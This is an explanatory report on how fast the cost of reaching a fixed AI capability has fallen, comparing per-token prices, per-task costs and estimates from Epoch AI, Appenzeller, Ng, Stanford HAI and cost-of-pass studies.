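# How fast the cost of running AI at a fixed capability has fallen

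## What it means for AI to get cheaper at a fixed capability

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic charge for its use by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. The best model on sale tends to be expensive, sometimes more expensive than the one it replaced. But the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen every year since these models first went on sale. A much cheaper model can do work that needed the most expensive one a year or two earlier. Published estimates of how fast this cost falls range from under 2 times a year to 900 times a year, in good part because researchers have measured different things and called them all "the price of AI".

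### Tokens and prices

Sellers charge for AI use by the token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's 2024 price page, *Language models*, equates 1,000 tokens with about 750 words. Sellers quote one price per million input tokens (the question, the instructions and any attached documents) and usually a higher price per million output tokens (the text the model produces). GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when it came out in March 2023, cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

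Even a single model usually has more than one price. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 for input and $50 for output. Customers paid half those prices if they were willing to wait for answers, double for faster ones, and a tenth of the input price for input OpenAI had stored from an earlier request.

To compare models, researchers usually combine the standard input and output prices into a weighted average, called a blended price. This is normally what "price per token" means. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts GPT-4 at $37.50, which matches a blend of three parts input to one part output: (3 × 30 + 60) / 4. The weights are a convention, but they can greatly change the measured price drop. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, costs $1.75 for input and $14 for output. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the input price fell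 17-fold and the output price about 4-fold, while the three-to-one blend fell about 8-fold.

### Benchmarks and thresholds

To compare costs at a fixed capability, researchers need a way to measure capability. In practice they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Two are very common in this literature. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for anyone outside their own field.

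A researcher then picks a threshold score and tracks the cost of achieving it over time. A popular choice is GPT-4's score at release. In Epoch AI's data, that was 86% on MMLU and 33% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four answers yields 25%. Any model that reaches the threshold counts, including those that far exceed it.

A capability threshold is a score on one test, so the price of matching GPT-4 depends on the test. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024, matched GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond at a blended price of $0.50. But it scored 71% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%, and the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that reached 86% at that date cost $15.

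### Price per token, cost per task, FLOP per task

Price per token is the easiest quantity to collect, since companies publish it. What a customer cares about is cost per task, the money it takes to answer one question or finish one job. The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

cost per task = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

A low price per token can still lead to a large bill if the model uses many tokens. Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and the customer pays for this text (the "thinking tokens") at the output price, often without seeing it.

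FLOP per task is a third quantity. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, the usual unit of computation in AI. A model uses roughly two FLOP per active parameter to read or produce one token. Its active parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to process that token, which may be all of its parameters or only a small part. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens gives the FLOP for the whole task.

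Here are two invented models which answer the same question equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Output price per million tokens | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per task | 1.2 cents | 2.05 cents |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| FLOP per task | 4 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^14 |

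Model B costs a quarter as much per token as Model A but about 1.7 times as much per task, because it generates eight times as many tokens. Yet it needs slightly less computation per task. This is possible because price depends on more than the amount of computation. The seller of B may take a larger profit margin or run the model on more expensive chips. Similarly, a price war could halve the price of B without changing its FLOP per task.

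Reversals like this are common in practice. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with what they cost to run on nine benchmarks. Across all pairs of models and all nine benchmarks, the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 21.8% of comparisons. The abstract of a later version, with twelve tasks, puts that share at 32%. In the nine-benchmark version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, yet the full set of tasks cost $643 on Gemini 3 Flash and $527 on GPT-5.2. On one competition mathematics problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 produced about 1,000 output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash more than 12,000.

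Thinking tokens account for most of these reversals. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of those tokens to zero, the number of reversals fell by 70%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the cost in the median run of a reasoning model. Choosing a smaller model does not guarantee a smaller bill either. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of token use, describes models that look efficient by parameter count or price per token but are expensive to run because they generate long reasoning that achieves little.

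The price per token can also rise while the cost of a task falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. OpenAI lists output tokens at $4.40 per million for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, so a study of token prices alone would have recorded a roughly threefold increase. The total output cost nevertheless fell from about $190 to $70, which Epoch AI rounds to a 3x reduction over eight months. The change in FLOP is unknown because OpenAI does not publish the number of active parameters in either model.

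### The cheapest-model frontier

Given a threshold and a measure of cost, we can trace the fall by plotting, for each date, the cost of the cheapest available model that reaches the threshold. This line is the cheapest-model frontier. Suppose the threshold is 60% on some benchmark, and four models appear over eighteen months.

| Release | Model | Score | Cost per task | Frontier at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
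| January 2024 | P | 60% | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| July 2024 | Q | 48% | 5 cents | 80 cents |
| January 2025 | R | 66% | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| July 2025 | S | 85% | 60 cents | 20 cents |

Model Q is very cheap, but it misses the 60% threshold, so it doesn't count toward the lowest price. Model R meets the threshold and sets a new low of 20 cents. Model S is the best of the four, but a customer who needs only 60% has no reason to pay more for it, so the lowest price stays at 20 cents.

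The lowest cost of reaching a fixed capability stays flat for months and then drops suddenly, so the measured rate of decline depends on the dates chosen. From January 2024 to January 2025, the cost fell by a factor of 4. It did not fall further by July 2025, so the rate over the full eighteen months is about 2.5x a year. Researchers reduce this sensitivity by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the price, but with only a few drops in the data, the fit can still shift considerably. The rate also depends on the capability threshold. With a threshold of 45%, Model Q would have cut the cost sixteenfold in six months.

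*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses a related line, the price-performance frontier, which covers all scores at once. It discards a model only if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower price. That rule would keep all four models in the table, although only P and R ever set the price of a 60% score. The paper also reports that the cost of running a benchmark on the top-scoring model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The cost at every fixed score can still fall while this happens, because the top-scoring model keeps changing.

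Customers can often choose how much reasoning a model does, so the same model may have a cheap, weaker setting and an expensive, stronger one. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, therefore treats an AI system's score as a function of the money, tokens or time it uses. The cost at a fixed score is then the amount at which the system reaches that score. Gundlach and colleagues take a simpler approach and count each reasoning level of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, as a separate model.

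### Why one model's own price hardly moves

Tracking one model's price keeps quality constant without the need for benchmarks, but it can miss price declines because companies seldom reprice an old model. They release a new one instead. OpenAI's price list of September 2026 still had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 and $60, the same as GPT-4's launch price three and a half years earlier. Yet in Epoch AI's data, the blended price of reaching GPT-4's MMLU score had fallen from $37.50 to $0.18 by February 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. That is a fall of about 200-fold in less than two years.

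Companies rarely change the price of a proprietary model after release, and GPT-4 is typical. In price records from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the token price of an existing proprietary model. Some price cuts apply only to a new version sold under the same name. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but $2.50 and $10 for the current one. Prices change more for open-weight models, because their parameters are public and any company can run them and compete on price. Epoch AI lists Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at $0.20 per million tokens in December 2023 and $0.13 in April 2024.

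Economists' price indices differ in how they treat new models. A matched-model index tracks each model's price from month to month, so it tends to miss the gain a customer makes by switching to a new model. A hedonic index is meant to capture that gain by using a regression to estimate the price change at constant quality, with new models included.

Average spending per token is also a poor guide, because it falls when businesses swap a strong model for a weak one, even if no list price changes. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a fall of 41%. But the share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

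### Converting between rates

Studies use several units for how fast the cost falls. The most common is the factor per year, where 10x means the same capability costs one tenth as much a year later. The other units can be calculated from this factor, F.

- The log rate is ln F, the natural logarithm of the factor.
- The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln F.
- The percentage fall per quarter is 100 × (1 − F^(−1/4)).

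| Factor per year | Log rate | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67x | 0.51 | 40% | 12% | about 16 months |
| 3x | 1.10 | 67% | 24% | 7.6 months |
| 5x | 1.61 | 80% | 33% | 5.2 months |
| 10x | 2.30 | 90% | 44% | 3.6 months |
| 13x | 2.56 | 92% | 47% | 3.2 months |

Percentages can mislead when prices fall this fast. A fall of 80% a year makes a task 125 times cheaper after three years, while a fall of 92% a year makes it about 1,950 times cheaper. Quarterly falls also can't be added together to get the annual fall. Four quarterly falls of 12% make an annual fall of 40%, not 48%, because each cut applies to a price that is already lower.

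Log rates add, so they are convenient for combining effects. If the price per token falls 6x in a year while the number of tokens needed for a task doubles, the cost per task falls 3x. In natural logs, this is 1.79 − 0.69 = 1.10.

The rate also matters for regulation. A FLOP/s cap legally limits how many operations per second an operator may use to run an AI system. As the FLOP needed for a given task fall, an operator can do more under the same cap. If they fall 3x in a year, a system running at the cap can do that task three times as often as it could the year before.

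## Price per token at a fixed score: estimates to March 2025

The first estimates of how fast AI was getting cheaper used publicly posted prices per token. They appeared between August 2024 and April 2025 and range from price declines of about 5x a year to 900x a year. All of them use the prices of a few dozen models, so most of the spread comes from the choice of starting model, test and dates.

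### Early estimates

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online AI courses, made one of the first calculations in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* (2024), a letter to his readers. GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens in March 2023, on a blend of 80% input and 20% output. Seventeen months later its successor GPT-4o cost $4. To turn this ninefold fall into an annual rate, Ng solved

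4/36 = (1 − p)^(17/12)

for p, the share of the price that disappears each year. The answer is 79%, or about 4.7x a year. The blend hardly matters here, since three-to-one weights give 4.6x. Ng also gave a rate of 87% a year (7.7x) for customers of OpenAI's batch service, which costs half as much but can take up to 24 hours to respond. That compares a slow service in 2024 with a fast one in 2023, so part of the fall is a discount for waiting.

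Ng tracked one company's flagship model, which improved over the period. In Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, against 33% for GPT-4. By August 2024, customers could match GPT-4's score on that benchmark with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 39% and, at $0.13, was about 290 times cheaper than GPT-4. On MMLU, the cheapest model at GPT-4's level was Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, or 17 times cheaper. Over seventeen months, prices therefore fell by about 55x a year at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond and 7x a year on MMLU. Ng's rate of 4.7x is too low for a fixed capability, slightly on MMLU and by a factor of more than ten on GPQA Diamond.

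*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, held the score fixed by plotting the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. It used old prices from the Internet Archive and took the plain average of input and output prices. It covered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, plus Meta's Llama models as sold by other hosts. In November 2021 the only model that qualified was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, cost $0.06 per million, which is a thousandfold fall, or 10x a year.

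Appenzeller repeated the exercise at an MMLU score of 83, which no model had reached before GPT-4. The price had fallen about 62-fold since March 2023, or about 12x a year. He concluded that 10x a year was a fairly good approximation for both scores. He also warned that developers may have trained models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose, and that he may have missed some cheaper models. He thought the decline might slow because some of its causes may not continue at the same pace. One was the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers inside the models, which he estimated had produced a gain of at least 4x.

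Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same rate in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the cost of "a given level of AI" falls about 10x every 12 months, but named no benchmark or dataset. His one example was a fall of about 150x in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Posted prices don't support the 150x figure. On Epoch AI's blend, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, a fifth of GPT-4's price. A new version in August lowered that to $4.38, for a total fall of 8.6x from GPT-4's price.

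Altman may have meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024. It cost $0.26, about 1/144 as much as GPT-4, and matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond but not on MMLU. But a fall of 150x in 14 to 16 months works out to 43x to 73x a year, so the example doesn't illustrate the 10x rule either.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field published in April, gives the most precise-looking of the early figures, a 280-fold fall. The price of matching GPT-3.5's 64.8% on MMLU fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when the cheapest model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. The estimate isn't independent of Epoch AI's own study, because Stanford HAI worked it out with Epoch AI from the same price data.

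The report gives the period as "approximately 1.5 years", as does Stanford HAI's ten-chart summary, *AI Index 2025* (2025). But the two dates are 22 months apart. A 280-fold fall over 22 months is about 21x a year, compared with 43x a year over 18 months.

A second example in the Stanford report is even more sensitive to dates. In the report, the price of scoring above 50% on GPQA Diamond falls from $15 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December 2024, which would be close to 4,000x a year. Epoch AI's table lists the $15 price for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and starting from that date gives a rate of about 80x a year.

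| Source | What it compares | Total fall | Months | Factor per year | Capability fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 9x | 17 | 4.7x | No |
| Appenzeller | MMLU score of 42 | 1,000x | 36 | 10x | Yes |
| Appenzeller | MMLU score of 83 | 62x | 20 | 12x | Yes |
| Altman | "A given level of AI" | not given | not given | 10x | In principle, but with no test named |
| Stanford HAI | MMLU score of 64.8 | 280x | 22 | 21x | Yes |

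### How Epoch AI measured the fall

In March 2025, Epoch AI published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, by Ben Cottier, Ben Snodin, David Owen and Tom Adamczewski. It extended Appenzeller's approach from one benchmark and two scores to six benchmarks and many more scores.

The six benchmarks included MMLU and GPQA Diamond. A third, HumanEval, tests whether a model can write short programs. MATH-500 and MATH level 5 are sets of mathematics problems, and the level 5 set is harder. The sixth, Chatbot Arena, uses human judges instead of an answer key. They compare the replies of two chatbots, and the results are used to calculate an Elo rating like those used in chess.

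The method has four steps.

1. On each benchmark, every model that beat all earlier models set a new threshold.
2. For each threshold, the researchers traced the cheapest-model frontier, keeping only the models that set a new low price.
3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time.
4. They reported a rate only if the line had at least four data points.

The line in step 3 has the form

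ln(price) = a − b × (time in years)

where b is the log rate and e^b is the factor per year. The researchers chose this form over a straight line through the prices themselves because it fitted much better. It assumes that prices fall by the same proportion each year.

The team blended input and output token prices at a ratio of three to one. For a model sold by its own developer, they used the developer's price. For open-weight models such as Llama, they used the median price across hosts. They counted a price change on an existing model as a new data point, so GPT-3 appears twice on the lowest MMLU line, at $60 in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022.

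Across all benchmarks and thresholds, Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Prices halved every 3.8 months at the slowest rate and every 1.2 months at the fastest. In Epoch AI's lead example, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 40x a year, close to the median.

### Recomputing the rate for GPT-4's score

Epoch AI's table contains the posted price of each model and the price on the fitted line at the same date. The rate for a line follows from any two of its fitted prices:

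factor per year = (earlier fitted price / later fitted price)^(1 / years between them)

Six models make up the line for GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond.

| Release | Model | Score | Posted price | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
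| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted price falls from $53.03 to $0.08 in 21 months, or about 41x a year, which is close to Epoch AI's 40x. The posted price falls from $37.50 to $0.12 over the same period, or about 27x a year.

The two differ because most of the fall happened within a few months in the middle of the period. Between late February and early May 2024, the cheapest qualifying price dropped from $6 to $0.13, a factor of 46. It then barely moved for seven months. Because the drop was so sudden, the straight line starts above the actual price in March 2023 and ends below the actual price in December 2024, so it is steeper than the overall change.

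Both rates are correct. The 27x rate compares what a customer would have paid at the start and at the end, while the fitted rate uses all six models and depends less on the first and last. The gap between them shows that a figure like "40x a year" has a wide margin of error even when the line seems to have plenty of data points.

The 40x estimate does hold up when Claude 3 Haiku is left out. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it assumed the same score as the June version because the two versions performed similarly on other tests. Haiku scored exactly 33%, so it would miss the threshold if GPT-4's true score were slightly higher. Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, would then have set new low prices in April 2024. Refitting the line with those two in Haiku's place again gives about 41x a year.

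### All 21 lines

The same arithmetic works for each of the 21 lines in Epoch AI's table. The rates below are approximate because they come from the fitted prices, which Epoch AI rounds to the cent.

| Benchmark | Score held fixed, and the model that set it | Data points | Months | Posted price, first to last | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9%, GPT-3 | 9 | 34 | $60 to $0.07 | 12x |
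| MMLU | 64.8%, GPT-3.5 | 7 | 22 | $20 to $0.07 | 16x |
| MMLU | 68%, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 19 | $2 to $0.07 | 9x |
| MMLU | 86%, GPT-4 | 5 | 23 | $37.50 to $0.18 | 16x |
| MMLU | 87%, GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 15 | $15 to $0.18 | 36x |
| GPQA Diamond | 33%, GPT-4 | 6 | 21 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 41x |
| GPQA Diamond | 50%, GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 13 | $15 to $0.12 | 46x |
| GPQA Diamond | 53%, GPT-4o | 4 | 7 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 870x |
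| GPQA Diamond | 56%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 8 | $6 to $0.18 | 250x |
| MATH-500 | 44%, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 16 | $3.25 to $0.07 | 18x |
| MATH-500 | 74%, GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 13 | $15 to $0.12 | 170x |
| MATH-500 | 79%, GPT-4o | 4 | 7 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 700x |
| MATH level 5 | 23%, GPT-4 | 5 | 18 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 73x |
| MATH level 5 | 36%, GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 13 | $15 to $0.12 | 160x |
| MATH level 5 | 48%, GPT-4o | 4 | 7 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 700x |
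| HumanEval | 67%, GPT-4 | 7 | 16 | $37.50 to $0.10 | 37x |
| HumanEval | 71%, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 18 | $3.25 to $0.12 | 9x |
| Chatbot Arena | 1106, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 19 | $2 to $0.07 | 10x |
| Chatbot Arena | 1186, GPT-4 | 6 | 19 | $37.50 to $0.07 | 76x |
| Chatbot Arena | 1256, GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 11 | $15 to $0.13 | 250x |
| Chatbot Arena | 1285, GPT-4o | 5 | 9 | $7.50 to $0.18 | 180x |

These figures are close to the ones Epoch AI published. The slowest lines are at about 9x (published as 9x), the median is 46x (50x), and the fastest is 870x (900x). The lowest MMLU line also supports Appenzeller's estimate of 10x. It gives 12x, and his threshold of 42 is close to GPT-3's 43.9%, although he used different weights and left out Google's models.

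Shorter lines in the table also tend to give faster rates. The eleven lines that cover 16 months or more all give rates below 80x a year, while the six that cover less than a year all give 180x or more. On MMLU, raising the threshold by one point, from GPT-4's 86% to GPT-4 Turbo's 87%, moves the start of the line eight months later and increases the rate from 16x to 36x a year. Lines for higher scores tend to start later, so these lines alone can't separate the effect of a higher score from that of a later start.

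The 21 lines are also not independent, because they share 36 distinct price observations and one cheap model can set a new low on several lines at once. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024, is the last point on nine of the lines.

### Where the 900x comes from

The fastest rate belongs to GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. Four models make up this line, the minimum Epoch AI allowed:

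- GPT-4o, May 2024, $7.50
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, $6.00
- Gemini 1.5 Pro (new version), September 2024, $2.19
- Phi 4, December 2024, $0.12

The fitted price falls from $11.09 to $0.21 in seven months, a factor of 53. At that pace it would fall about 870-fold in a full year, but nobody observed such a fall. The price customers saw dropped from $7.50 to $0.12, about 62-fold, and by early February 2025 no model in Epoch AI's data was cheaper than Phi 4 at that score.

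Most of the drop comes from Phi 4. A line through only the first three models would fall at about 32x a year. Phi 4 only just qualified, scoring 53% against a threshold of 53%, and could easily have fallen below the threshold in another run. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 percentage points. When it compared 33 of its results with those of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, the two differed by 2.9 points on average.

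If Phi 4 had scored one percentage point lower, the next models to set new lows would have been DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48 in late December, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 in February 2025. Refitting the line with these two in place of Phi 4 gives about 150x a year instead of roughly 900x.

The two 700x lines don't add much support because they are the same price series under two benchmark names. Both start with GPT-4o, go through GPT-4o mini and a later version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and end with Phi 4.

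### Where the 9x comes from

Three of the slower trends, on MMLU, HumanEval and Chatbot Arena, start from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The posted price of scoring 68% on MMLU fell from $2 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024. The fitted rate of decline is about 9x a year.

The starting price is low because OpenAI had just cut its price tenfold, a drop that a line starting with GPT-3.5 Turbo leaves out. GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to the end of November 2022, cost $20. Three months later, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 and scored 3 points higher on MMLU.

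Lowering the threshold to GPT-3.5's 64.8% adds GPT-3.5 to the same six models, so the fit includes the drop again and the rate rises from 9x to 16x a year. Stanford HAI's 280-fold fall uses the same threshold and works out to 21x a year when calculated from the first and last posted prices alone. The fitted rate is lower because the line starts at $10, while the first posted price was $20.

Rates of 9x, 16x and 21x are all defensible for roughly the same level of ability over roughly the same period. A customer who used GPT-3.5 in late 2022 saw the whole fall in price, while one who started in March 2023 got the tenfold cut from the start and saw a slower decline afterwards.

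### Did the fall speed up in 2024?

The fastest trend lines all began after January 2024, so Epoch AI tested whether prices in general had started to fall faster. When it dropped the data from before that month and refitted the lines, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. Rates rose overall even for scores that models had first reached before 2024, so Epoch AI suggested that price declines had recently accelerated across benchmarks and performance levels.

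The table supports this for some scores but not all. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU score, a fit to the four models since January 2024 gives a price decline of more than 20x a year, up from 9x. At GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the rate falls from about 41x to 25x, because the price hardly changed after May 2024. At GPT-3's MMLU score, it falls from 12x to between 3x and 4x. The price of reaching that score was already down to $0.13 per million tokens by April 2024, and it fell to $0.07 by October.

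The 200x median has the same problems as the 900x line. Cutting off the early data leaves shorter lines with fewer points, and every line that starts with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays in the sample unchanged. Prices fell very quickly for many scores in 2024, but it is much less certain that a 200x pace could last for several years.

### What a price per token leaves out

These rates are all for posted prices, which include the seller's profit. Epoch AI thought lower margins might explain some of the drops, though it found no clear evidence for this, and it did not try to estimate how much each cause contributed. Ng expected competition to push prices down further, because companies that host an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 don't have to recover the cost of developing it.

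*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that Appenzeller and Epoch AI both combined proprietary and open-weight models. Among openly licensed models alone, prices fell considerably more slowly, and the rates varied less across quality levels. Part of the price decline Epoch AI found may therefore come from switching between sellers of proprietary models and sellers of open-weight ones.

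Price per token doesn't account for the number of tokens used, so Epoch AI excluded reasoning models. It checked six of the lines against the full cost of running the benchmark, which had fallen at similar rates. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell by 400x a year and the cost of the evaluation by 200x. (The fitted prices in the table give about 250x for that line, perhaps because the check used a different set of models.) This twofold difference is small compared with the range of 9x to 900x, but the check covers only models that answer without long reasoning. Later studies that count every token have mostly found slower declines.

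Benchmark scores can also exaggerate what a cheap model can do. Developers may accidentally train on the test questions or use knowledge of a benchmark to guide training, and Epoch AI thought the second practice had become more common since 2024. If either practice inflates the scores of newer small models, they reach a given score before they match the older model's capability, and the measured price falls faster than the price of that capability.

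Epoch AI cautioned from the start that it was less clear whether the fastest drops would persist, because they had all happened within the previous year. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (December 2025), which looked back on the study, described the fall between April 2023 and March 2025 only as ">10x and larger" and did not mention the 900x at the top of the original range.

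## Cost of a whole task: studies of 2025 and early 2026

Price per token was a tolerable measure of cost while models gave short answers. Epoch AI's March 2025 study left out reasoning models, which generate many more tokens. But these models soon had the highest scores in mathematics and science, so studies of current AI had to include them, and researchers began measuring the cost of a whole task instead. Their main estimates of how fast this cost has fallen range from about 3x to 65x a year.

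### How reasoning models broke the per-token measure

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, costs less than half as much per token as GPT-4o. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) ran both models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students.

| | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $2.50 | $1.10 |
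| Output price per million tokens | $10.00 | $4.40 |
| Cost of one attempt at a problem | about 1 cent | about 7 cents |
| Correct attempts | 15% | 53% |

In a study of token prices, o1-mini would count as a 56% price cut, but switching to it would have raised the bill about sevenfold for a customer who was happy with GPT-4o's score.

Reasoning models' outputs have also been growing, by about 5x each year according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *OckBench*. At that pace, a tenfold fall in the token price over a year would only halve the cost of an average reply. The longer replies also earn higher scores, so the cost of a fixed score would not necessarily halve too. In 151 benchmark runs, *The Reasoning Tax* found that extra tokens raised scores more on problems that need several steps of inference than on questions that mostly test recall.

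Token prices alone can also understate progress. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the price of an input token fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. That is only about 2x a year, but GPT-5.6 Luna can do far more than GPT-3 could.

### What one correct answer costs

Erol and colleagues proposed a measure that combines cost and accuracy:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct

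If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a customer needs four attempts on average, so a correct answer costs 8 cents. The cost is infinite if the model can never solve the problem, so the researchers included a human expert as an alternative to the models. They priced an expert's answer at $20 for an AIME problem (12 minutes at $100 an hour), $12 for a MATH-500 problem and $58 for a GPQA Diamond question. They took the cheapest option for each problem, human or model, and averaged these costs over the benchmark. They tested ten models on six benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem.

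They chose the cheapest option for each problem separately, which changes which model comes out cheaper. With GPT-4o and a human expert available, the average AIME problem cost $14.01, compared with $4.80 for o1-mini and a human, because GPT-4o kept failing on the same hard problems and more attempts didn't help. Dividing each model's average cost on AIME by its average accuracy reverses the ranking, giving about 7 cents per correct answer for GPT-4o and 13 cents for o1-mini.

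To measure the trend from May 2024 to February 2025, Erol and colleagues fitted the curve

cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

where t is the time in months and c is a floor that the cost approaches. The halving time, ln 2 / b, came to 2.6 months on MATH-500 and 7.1 months on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues converted these into factors of 24.5x and 3.23x a year, since 2^(12/2.6) = 24.5 and 2^(12/7.1) = 3.23.

Those factors describe only the part of the cost above the floor, so they can differ a lot from the fall in the total. When GPT-4o was the only model in the study, an average MATH-500 problem cost $0.96. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, cut that to $0.21 or less in January 2025, a fall of at least 9x a year. On AIME, the cost fell from $14.01 to $2.03 or less once OpenAI's o3-mini came out, or about 15x a year or more. At 3.23x a year, which halves the cost every 7.1 months,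 it would have fallen by 57% over that period, but it fell by more than 85%. The 3.23x figure therefore understates the fall in the paper's own data, and the total cost probably did not fall more slowly on AIME than on MATH-500.

Most of the remaining cost is the human expert's fee. One attempt by o3-mini at an AIME problem costs about 2 cents, so the $2.03 average comes almost entirely from the roughly one problem in ten that still needs a $20 expert. When the researchers used Indian tutoring rates instead of American ones, the average fell to $0.49, even though no model's price had changed. On hard benchmarks, cost-of-pass mainly reflects how many problems still need a person. It doesn't measure the cost of reaching a fixed score, so neither 24.5x nor 3.23x is directly comparable with Epoch AI's rates.

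Cost-of-pass also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer for free. To show the problem with this, Erol and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to guess at random on GPQA Diamond. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, while the best real result was $8.07. They recommend excluding random guessers, or requiring several correct answers in a row.

### Three rates from the same data

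Håvard Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, tracked the cheapest model to reach each accuracy level on it from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps. The benchmark has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and gets five tries to improve it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for $0.0014 per task, roughly 430 times less.

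Ihle set the starting cost of each level to 1, sampled all the levels monthly and fitted one line to the pooled data. He did the same with Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. He fitted the line in three ways on each benchmark.

| How the fit treats points that are off the line | WeirdML: halving time | Factor per year | Aider Polyglot: halving time | Factor per year |
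|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost is off, the date is exact | 2.37 months | 33x | 2.43 months | 31x |
| Both are off | 1.99 months | 65x | 1.41 months | 365x |
| The date is off, the cost is exact | 1.67 months | 146x | 1.03 months | 3,200x |

The three methods disagree because the points don't lie exactly on a line. Ordinary regression minimises the vertical distances to the line and gives the shallowest slope, while swapping the axes minimises the horizontal distances and gives the steepest. The ratio of the shallowest slope to the steepest equals r², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. It is about 0.70 on WeirdML (1.67 / 2.37) and 0.42 on Aider Polyglot. The Aider data covered little more than a year and lacked many of the small, cheap models, so the choice of method matters much more there.

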